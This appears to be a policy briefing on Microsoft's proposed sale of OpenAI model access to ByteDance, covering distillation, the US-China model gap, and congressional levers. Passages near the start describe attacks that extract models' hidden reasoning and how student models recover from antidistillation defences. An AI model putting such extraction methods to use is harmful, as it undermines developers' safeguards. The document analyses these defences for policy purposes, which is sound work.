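OpenAI has made its hidden reasoning much harder to extract. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). These rates are averages (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*), so some kinds of attempt may succeed more often. OpenAI also chose the tests, and outsiders may find approaches it did not try.

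It is uncertain how much this protects against a customer who trains only on what Azure displays. OpenAI trained student models for coding and defensive security work and found that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. But in mathematics, Javaheri and colleagues found that students trained on the visible output of commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, gained about as much after reinforcement learning as they would have from the full hidden reasoning. Allouah and colleagues also found that students recovered some ability from commercial models' summaries.

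Both results can be true, because OpenAI tested different skills and described its reinforcement learning as light. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its main safeguard works. A cautious reading is that hiding the reasoning makes distillation slower or more expensive, but that a company able to do extensive reinforcement learning, as ByteDance is, can recover much of the difference.

Azure may not have all of OpenAI's protections. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes combining model training with safeguards, detection and enforcement. Any resistance to distillation that OpenAI trains into a model remains when the model runs in Microsoft's data centres, including those in Singapore. But Microsoft would have to provide the software that checks answers for leaked reasoning and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Neither company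 has said publicly which of these protections apply to Azure customers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could also help solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). One approach is to alter a model's answers slightly so that they remain useful to people but are less useful for training a student model. The best-known version, antidistillation sampling, makes the teacher model less likely to choose the tokens that would help a student most.

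Allouah and colleagues found that the defence worked well against a student that treated every answer equally, whose GSM8K score fell from 57% to 34%. Against a student that gave more weight to the most useful answers, the score fell only to 52%. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 percentage points and nearly tripled the time it needed to write an answer. A faster defence of their own increased the time by 64% and reduced the more selective student's score to 49%.

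Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether antidistillation sampling holds up against reinforcement learning. At settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, the student caught up almost completely with one trained on unaltered answers. Only a setting that reduced the teacher's performance by 86% had a lasting effect, and Microsoft would struggle to sell such poor answers to any customer, including ByteDance.

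### Detecting distillation afterwards

Microsoft might be able to prove distillation with a watermark, even if it cannot prevent it. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's text. At each step, the model is slightly more likely to choose from a secret part of its vocabulary, and that part changes from step to step. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a detector can count how often these choices appear. Another model trained on enough of this text picks up the same bias.

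Tom Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that they could detect when a model had trained on watermarked text, even when as little as 5% of its training text was watermarked, with a p-value below 0.00001. A model that had never seen the watermark would produce such a strong signal less than once in 100,000 tests. This low false-alarm rate would matter in a dispute between companies. The rate of missed cases is harder to state because it depends on how much watermarked text the model trained on and how much other training followed.

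For this to work against ByteDance, Microsoft or OpenAI would have to watermark the answers before selling them. Neither has announced that it watermarks text sold through Azure. Without a watermark, an investigator has to judge whether ByteDance copied GPT from similarities in style or unusual mistakes, which two models can share because both learned from the same web pages. Watermarking every customer's answers would slightly distort them all, so Microsoft might prefer to watermark only the answers it sells to customers who develop competing models. ByteDance could accept watermarking as a condition of the new contract if it uses GPT only for the purposes that Microsoft believes it does.

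## Weighing what a refusal would change

ByteDance would lose little if Microsoft turned down only the additional $500 million. It could keep using OpenAI's models where they help most and move other work, such as routine customer service, to cheaper models. If ByteDance is distilling OpenAI's models, its existing access is more than enough to continue. A refusal would matter more if Microsoft also ended that access, and the effect would then depend on what ByteDance could use instead.

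### ByteDance's substitutes

If Microsoft refused to sell, ByteDance's nearest substitute would be its own Doubao models. When ByteDance launched Doubao 2.0 in February 2026, it said the model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Developers tend to choose comparisons that favour their own models. In June ByteDance was still on track to pay Microsoft $1 billion a year, largely for OpenAI's models, which suggests that Doubao compares less well than ByteDance said.

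ByteDance may buy some of those models for reasons other than quality. Its coding tool Trae lets programmers outside China choose among several developers' models, and a subscriber who wants GPT may not accept ByteDance's Doubao. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to their subsidiaries abroad. As a result, Trae stopped offering Claude to its international users two months later, but it kept the models of Anthropic's American competitors, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

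If Microsoft refused, Google would be an obvious alternative. It has served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, so Chinese ownership alone does not rule out a sale. OpenAI also has deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, but it has had good reason to keep more control over their customers than over Microsoft's.

Fraudulent accounts and unofficial resellers would be a poor way for ByteDance to get GPT for its products, because the supplier could close the accounts at any time and leave TikTok's users without a help desk. They would work better for distillation, which only requires collecting enough answers before the accounts close. A refusal by Microsoft would therefore disrupt ByteDance's ordinary uses of GPT more reliably than it would prevent copying.

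ByteDance could also use other Chinese developers' open-weight models. Chinese developers are now the global default for such models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models will not stay free to download. Some new licences already require large commercial users such as ByteDance to negotiate separate agreements. But a competitor in Beijing could still sell ByteDance access to its models.

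Replacing OpenAI's models with Doubao or an open-weight model would take chips, which are harder for ByteDance to get than money. At $2 an hour, renting an H100 around the clock costs about $17,500 a year. If a quarter of ByteDance's $1 billion pays for computing, Microsoft is running the equivalent of about 14,000 H100s for it. If ByteDance is one of the several major Chinese internet companies that reportedly obtained about 10,000 H200s each, it might need all of its H200s to replace Azure. The one-quarter share is a guess, and Doubao may need fewer chips for the same work, but losing the computing could hurt ByteDance as much as losing the models. ByteDance could pay a foreign data centre to run the substitute, but the operator would face the same uncertainty about the November chip rule as Microsoft.

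### How far Chinese models are behind

Most estimates measure the gap by how long ago the best American models, or the best models with unpublished weights, were as capable as the best Chinese or open-weight model is now.

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is about σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting this formula to many models and benchmarks at once lets Epoch compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Epoch has a separate index for cyber skills, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

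The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran its own set of benchmarks for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has also published an estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, measures the performance gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the service's figures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later percentage.

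| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average, or 8 ECI points |
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
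| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and leading American models | 4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | Around 3% |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. Epoch's seven-month average includes several years of older models, and CAISI tested a single model in April. Epoch's four-month figure is more recent, but it leaves out Chinese models with unpublished weights. If ByteDance's best model is ahead of the open ones, its gap is smaller than four months.

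The choice of method can greatly change the estimated gap, as the blogger scaling01 explained in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January, a new one scored 150 in May, and a Chinese model scores 146 in September. Counting from January gives a gap of eight months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better than the January one, while counting from May gives four months, which is too short. scaling01 prefers to draw a straight line between the two American scores, which passes 146 in the middle of March and gives a gap of between five and six months. Some of the difference between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight could come from such choices.

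The percentages are harder to use. If an American model scores 95% on a test and a Chinese one scores 92%, the Chinese score is about 3% lower, but the Chinese model makes 60% more mistakes. The gap in scores also shrinks automatically as the leading models approach full marks. China Daily is a state newspaper, so an assessor should find the original measurement before relying on its 3% figure.

Chinese models can be close to American ones overall and still lag far behind in one skill. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026)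 reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. On the day NIST published the assessment, Bloomberg Intelligence put the general gap for June at 6%.

### Why the value of access depends on the gap

ByteDance gains from buying GPT only to the extent that GPT is better, cheaper or easier to get than the next-best model. Without access, ByteDance would use models about four to eight months behind. This disadvantage would last as long as American developers stayed ahead, because their models would keep improving while the Chinese ones caught up.

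How much this matters depends on the work, as Epoch's formula shows with some invented numbers. Suppose the American model leads by 1 on the scale inside the formula's S-shaped curve. On an easy task, such as answering a common question about a TikTok account, it might succeed 98% of the time and Doubao 95%. On a hard programming task, the same lead could mean 62% and 38%. ByteDance could therefore switch its help desk to Doubao without much harm but might lose a lot on difficult software work.

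Distillation also becomes less valuable as the gap narrows, since it helps most when the teacher model is well ahead. A small gap therefore weakens both main arguments for refusing. It also weakens the argument that selling keeps Chinese companies dependent, because a customer with a good alternative can switch. So advocates of selling can't fully claim both that ByteDance would hardly notice a refusal and that the sale gives the United States influence over it.

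### The case for refusing

Bangura reported that OpenAI fears the deal would help Chinese companies distil its models. Microsoft could reply that ByteDance can already buy all the answers it needs. This is a good reply if the decision is only about the extra $500 million, but ending all access would force ByteDance to use fraudulent accounts or another seller. A company with so much business in the West might not risk being caught in fraud.

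Moolenaar's objection is broader, because he does not want American companies to help China catch up in AI. GPT could help ByteDance's engineers write better software, including software for Doubao. The best reply is that much of the spending reportedly supports business outside China, and answering customers' questions there does not advance Chinese AI research. Even so, running a help desk on Azure frees more of ByteDance's own chips for training. Moolenaar's argument is therefore reasonable even if ByteDance uses every answer innocently, although nobody outside the two companies knows how much ByteDance benefits.

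Refusing would also match the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not sell their models in China and whose refusals achieve less while Microsoft sells GPT there. Microsoft could point out that OpenAI and Google have both served Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. That is partly a charge of hypocrisy, which does not make the sale safer, but it also shows that Microsoft can't bring about a united refusal alone. If Google sold to ByteDance instead, ByteDance would still have an American model close to the frontier, and Microsoft would have given up the revenue.

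### The case for selling

Microsoft has continued these sales but has not publicly defended the November deal. Its clearest known defence of the business is Althoff's speech to sales staff in 2025.

The sale would add little to Microsoft's revenue, which was $281.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. ByteDance's reported $1 billion a year would be about 0.35% of that, and probably nearer 0.3% of Microsoft's current revenue, which has grown since. Even if ByteDance spent the additional $500 million in a single year, its share would be only about half a per cent. Under the published terms, OpenAI would receive none of this revenue. Income for American firms is therefore a weak argument for the sale, and OpenAI could lose more from copying than Microsoft would earn.

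Supporters of selling can also argue that it makes Chinese companies rely on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended chip sales this way in July 2025, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Khanna, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, has also been open to chip sales, though he has taken no public position on Microsoft's deal.

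The argument applies less well to models than to chips. Adapting software written for Nvidia's chips to a Chinese chip may take a programmer months. Changing the model behind a customer service tool can be as simple as sending the same question to a different address, though the company should test the new answers first. Trae replaced Claude without shutting down. ByteDance also trains its own models, so it has more protection against a cut-off than most customers.

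Selling AI to ByteDance gives an American company some view of how ByteDance uses it. Microsoft would have no such view if ByteDance ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. But the advantage depends on how closely Microsoft monitors that use, and the company reportedly monitors Chinese customers no more closely than others. Stricter monitoring would make this argument for selling much stronger.

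The last argument is that refusing would achieve little because close substitutes exist. The measurements partly support this, especially for easy work. A supporter of refusing could answer that the substitutes are close partly because Chinese developers trained them on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. If so, selling access now helps produce the substitutes that later make refusal seem pointless. It is hard to judge how serious this objection is, because nobody knows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. It also applies to ByteDance only if ByteDance distils, or if other developers distil through its account.

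### The House investigation of Chinese models in American companies

Two days after his statement on Microsoft, Moolenaar published *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026), which examines why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees began their investigation in April. They looked at, among other things, the models' origins and training data, possible distillation, and whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

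The committees used three companies as case studies: Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They collected documents and internal evaluations from the companies, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers and federal agencies.

The Airbnb evidence is the most concrete. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on customised versions of Qwen, handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on a US provider's computers. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. The committees called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases show that large companies use these models but not how common this is.

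The committees found that American companies choose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at that price. The chairmen had made similar points in their July letter to DoorDash. Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models.

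The committees' main historical comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about both in 2012, but American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think AI models could be harder to remove, because anyone can download, modify and rename them.

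The committees also said that the assumption of a six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, another Zhipu model. The committees' stronger point is that anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, whereas a company that sells access can refuse dangerous requests.

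The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are "helping supply the data that trains" Chinese models. Moolenaar can use this finding to argue against selling answers to a Chinese developer, but it does not establish that ByteDance trains on the answers it buys from Microsoft.

The committees made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, these include:

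- starting an American open-weight initiative;
- setting a standard for disclosing where models come from, and creating a list of the AI components in a product;
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- testing Chinese models systematically.

Other recommendations would penalize illicit extraction, which would matter to ByteDance if investigators found that it had distilled American models in violation of the sellers' terms.

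None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies think tank, supported the report and said companies would always accept security risks to cut their initial costs. Two senior House Republicans have also urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

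### Whether dependence is also a reason to sell

Microsoft could use the committees' concern about dependence to argue for selling. If Airbnb's use of Qwen could give Beijing influence over an American company, ByteDance's use of GPT should give Washington influence over a Chinese one. ByteDance is more exposed in the short term. Airbnb has a copy of Qwen that Alibaba can't take back, while Microsoft could stop answering ByteDance's requests immediately if the contract allowed it.

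ByteDance can prepare for that, however, because it has its own models and is free to use other Chinese ones. The committees believe American companies lack an affordable American open-weight alternative. The risks also differ. The committees worry that a Chinese model could carry hidden behaviour into American products, or that new licences could make it expensive to keep using. The main worry about the sale to ByteDance is what the company could learn from the model, and greater use increases both that risk and ByteDance's dependence.

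The argument for selling is stronger for a customer that uses GPT to run its products and cannot train a competitor. A Chinese retailer with no AI laboratory might come to depend on GPT without being able to copy it. ByteDance is close to the opposite case. Dependence would also give the United States influence only if it were willing to withdraw access, and ByteDance would have a strong reason to switch permanently after the first cut-off.

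## Choosing among the means Congress has to stop the sale

Congress cannot quickly stop the sale on its own. Its members can question and embarrass Microsoft, but only the executive branch or a new law could forbid the sale, and a new law would probably take a year or more. The table lists Congress's options, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | Who can use it | Time needed | What it can compel | How it fails |
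|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Any member | Hours | Nothing | The company ignores it |
| Briefing | Any member or committee can ask | Days to weeks | Nothing, though knowingly false answers can be a crime | The company delays or stays vague |
| Letter with questions | Any member or committee | Weeks | Nothing | The company answers only the easy questions |
| Hearing | A committee's chair | At least a week's notice, as a rule, in the Select Committee | Sworn answers from witnesses who come | The witness declines, or members make speeches |
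| Subpoena | The Select Committee's chair, and most other committees | Days to issue, months or years to enforce | Documents and testimony | The recipient stalls until the Congress ends |
| Pressure on the Commerce Department | Any member, but mainly the committees that oversee it | Days to months | Nothing directly, but Commerce could demand a licence | The administration favours the sale |
| Condition on federal contracts | Congress by law, or an agency in its own rules | Often one to two years, plus a phase-in | A choice between the government and the Chinese customer | Agencies grant waivers |
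| Direct ban | Both chambers and the president | Usually more than a year | An end to the sale | The bill stalls, or the president doesn't enforce it |

### What the Select Committee may do

The Select Committee can investigate Microsoft but cannot vote on a bill. The U.S. House resolution that created it, *H. Res. 11* (2023), lets it hold hearings and send legislative proposals to the permanent (standing) committees that handle bills. POPVOX's tracking page, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, lists 13 hearings and no markups, the meetings at which committees amend and approve bills.

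The committee has still influenced policy. By 2024 it had used its scrutiny to warn Wall Street and Silicon Valley to police their investments in China, according to ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024). Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, credit it with early work that helped other members of Congress with several laws. One was the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal contracts involving certain Chinese biotechnology companies.

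In most other respects the committee has the powers of a standing committee, including the power to subpoena testimony and documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee* give that power to the chair alone. Moolenaar could therefore subpoena Microsoft without a vote or the Democrats' consent. He could demand the ByteDance contract, Microsoft's usage records and its correspondence with OpenAI. A promise of confidentiality to ByteDance would not entitle Microsoft to refuse.

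Enforcing a subpoena is slower. If Microsoft refused, the full House would have to vote to hold it in contempt, and the Justice Department would then decide whether to prosecute. The House could sue instead, but such cases can outlast a Congress, and a House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends.

### A mandate that ends in January

The House's *H. Res. 5* (2025) renewed the committee only for the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. The committee must submit its reports by 31 December. On 6 December, Moolenaar had four weeks left in which he was certain to have the chair's powers.

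He will almost certainly lose the chair after that, because the Speaker chooses the Select Committee's chair and Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). Khanna, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, would be a natural choice. A minority can hold only unofficial sessions with willing witnesses, such as the "shadow hearing" on human rights in China announced in the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2026).

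The new House will decide in January whether to keep the Select Committee on the CCP. Moolenaar argued for keeping it in a committee statement on 9 November, citing competition in AI. Doshi and Wessel also want Democrats to keep it, but with more attention to American industry, human rights and possible cooperation with China, including on AI. They concede that it overlaps with other committees. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat expected to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to move its work into that committee, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

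Waiting would help Microsoft less than this suggests. A Democratic chair could reissue the subpoena, and the law firm K&L Gates expects more investigations affecting companies, in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). If Meeks succeeded, the inquiry could move to a committee that, unlike the Select Committee, can handle export-control bills.

### What requests achieved with Nvidia and TikTok

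On 4 November, Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for a closed-door briefing on 18 November. They wanted to know about his contacts with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, according to AsiaOne's *Key Republicans seek briefing from Nvidia CEO over Chinese spy allegations* (2026). The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials concluded the former executive was passing information to Beijing. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and gave Huang until 11 November to accept the date or propose another, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek Nvidia answers on China claims* (2026).

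House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, 27 days after the letter (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had previously disputed allegations that Megaspeed smuggled its chips. Huang's admission was more general than those allegations, but it was still useful for the committee to have on the record.

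Microsoft may not respond as quickly as Nvidia did, because it faces only a request from one committee about a sale that is probably lawful. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, faced allegations involving a suspected spy and pressure from senators of both parties, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Even that questioning did not by itself restrict any of Nvidia's sales. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asking why the government had let Huang put national security at risk. Her question would apply to Microsoft as well, because the government decides what American firms may export.

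A company can easily put off a voluntary session. TikTok pulled out of a Select Committee event in August, according to Kommersant, and is now due at the public round table on 15 December. A round table is usually less formal than a hearing, and participants may not have to take an oath.

The planned subjects are Chinese influence over TikTok's algorithms and the protection of Americans' data. Members could also ask who has paid for the American app's use of OpenAI's models since the app separated from ByteDance. TikTok's representatives may know who paid, but they are unlikely to know the terms ByteDance is negotiating with Microsoft.

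Moolenaar should therefore give Microsoft a mid-December deadline and be ready to issue a subpoena if it declines. Without a deadline, his request could easily still be unanswered when his time as chairman ends.

### Pressing the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department could act faster than Congress, since BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single exporter by letter. Members of Congress cannot order BIS to do so, but they can make officials explain why it hasn't. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could ask him then whether the November chip rule covers Microsoft's service to ByteDance.

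Lutnick may not want to restrict the sale, given his past defence of selling chips to China. Microsoft can also lobby against restrictions. It and others urged the administration not to ban new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data within data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The Select Committee publicly supported a ban. Two people told Reuters that officials were considering a ban limited to very fast models, which manufacturers are not expected to produce in large numbers until 2028. This narrower ban would spare Microsoft most of the disruption it feared, though nobody has shown that the company's lobbying led to the option.

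### Microsoft's defence contracts

Moolenaar is right that Microsoft has important contracts with the Pentagon. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle to compete for cloud orders worth up to $9 billion in total under its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Much of the Pentagon's staff also uses Microsoft's email and office software. In 2025, Microsoft handed the defence company Anduril the lead on another project, worth up to about $22 billion, to make headsets for soldiers.

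Microsoft also had a dispute with the Pentagon over China in 2025. In July ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The engineers gave instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered the commands but often lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful one.

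Three days after the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern in August and ordered an outside audit. The Pentagon then tightened its rules for cloud suppliers, and in December 2025 Congress banned people in China and several other countries from accessing the department's cloud systems.

The dispute over the engineers gives Congress a reason to question Microsoft's judgement about risks involving China. It is weaker evidence against the ByteDance sale, because the engineers were helping to run Pentagon systems, while ByteDance would use models on commercial computers. No public report suggests that ByteDance could reach Pentagon data this way. Moolenaar did not name a contract that the sale would breach, so his Pentagon argument is best understood as a proposal that defence suppliers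 should accept limits on whom else they sell to.

### A contract condition modelled on the Huawei ban

Congress has already used federal contracts to change how companies deal with Chinese firms. Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019 has two main parts:

- **Part A**, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying products or services that rely on certain equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese companies.
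- **Part B**, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as an essential or substantial part of any system, even in unrelated business.

Suppose a company makes uniforms for the Army and runs its sales office in Europe on Huawei network equipment. Part A does not affect the contract, because the uniforms contain no Huawei equipment. Under Part B, however, the company must make a reasonable inquiry into its own systems and declare what it finds. Unless an exception applies, the Army cannot sign a new contract until the company replaces the equipment or the Army obtains a waiver.

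Part B of Section 889 would be the better model for a clause on ByteDance because it covers a contractor's private business, but it restricts what contractors use, and Microsoft would be selling. A closer precedent is Section 812 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, which covers some consulting firms that work for both the Pentagon and the Chinese government or certain Chinese companies. These firms must give up one side of the business or have a plan to manage the conflict of interest.

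Congress could bar agencies from buying cloud services from any company that sells access to advanced AI models to businesses headquartered in China. Microsoft would probably drop ByteDance to keep its federal contracts, since ByteDance accounts for only about 0.3% of its revenue. The ban would also apply to Google, another Pentagon cloud supplier. That would answer one of the better objections to Microsoft refusing alone, which is that ByteDance could simply move its business to Google.

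The clause would be hard to draft because Congress would have to decide how capable a model must be to fall under it, and whether it covers a Singapore subsidiary or TikTok's American joint venture. An AI company with no federal contracts could still sell to ByteDance. The Pentagon would also find it hard to replace Microsoft, so officials might grant a waiver if the company refused to stop selling to ByteDance. The Pentagon itself needed a temporary waiver when Part B took effect.

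A legal challenge would be less of an obstacle. Huawei sued over Section 889, and a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2020, finding that Congress could choose whom the government does business with.

Time is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to stop the November deal. The BIOSECURE Act took almost two years to become law, from January 2024 to December 2025. Part B took effect two years after the president signed it. Congress usually passes the annual defence act in December, so a clause not already in this year's text would probably have to wait until late 2027.

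Congress can move faster when both parties agree. The law that forced ByteDance to divest TikTok's US business took 50 days from its introduction in March 2024 to the president's signature. But ByteDance did not complete the separation until January 2026, after President Trump had repeatedly postponed enforcement. A president who opposed a direct ban on selling model access could delay its enforcement too.

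### Questions for the Microsoft briefing

A briefing is the best place to start, because many of the arguments about the sale depend on facts that only Microsoft and ByteDance have. Members should ask for the draft contract and usage records beforehand, so that Microsoft cannot answer only in general terms. They should then ask:

1. Would ByteDance buy only model access, or also rented chips, reserved capacity or fine-tuning?
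2. Which ByteDance company would sign, how long would the contract run, and would it cover TikTok's American joint venture?
3. Has Microsoft asked BIS whether the November rule applies, and what was the answer?
4. How many tokens did ByteDance use last year, broken down by model, subsidiary and country?
5. How much of that use came from the teams that develop Doubao, and for what work?
6. Does the contract forbid ByteDance to train models on the answers, and would ByteDance accept watermarked answers?
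7. Can Microsoft's staff review ByteDance's requests, or does ByteDance have an exemption?
8. How many of ByteDance's requests has the monitoring system flagged, and what did Microsoft do about them?
9. What did Microsoft conclude about ByteDance's use of GPT data in 2023, and has OpenAI given it any evidence of distillation since?
10. On what grounds could Microsoft suspend ByteDance's existing access, and how quickly?
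11. Do any of the staff or systems that serve ByteDance also serve the Pentagon?

If members have time to settle only one question before January, they should find out how much each part of ByteDance uses Microsoft's AI. Heavy use by the Doubao teams would justify a subpoena for more detailed logs, while use mainly by TikTok's customer service abroad would weaken the case for stopping the sale.
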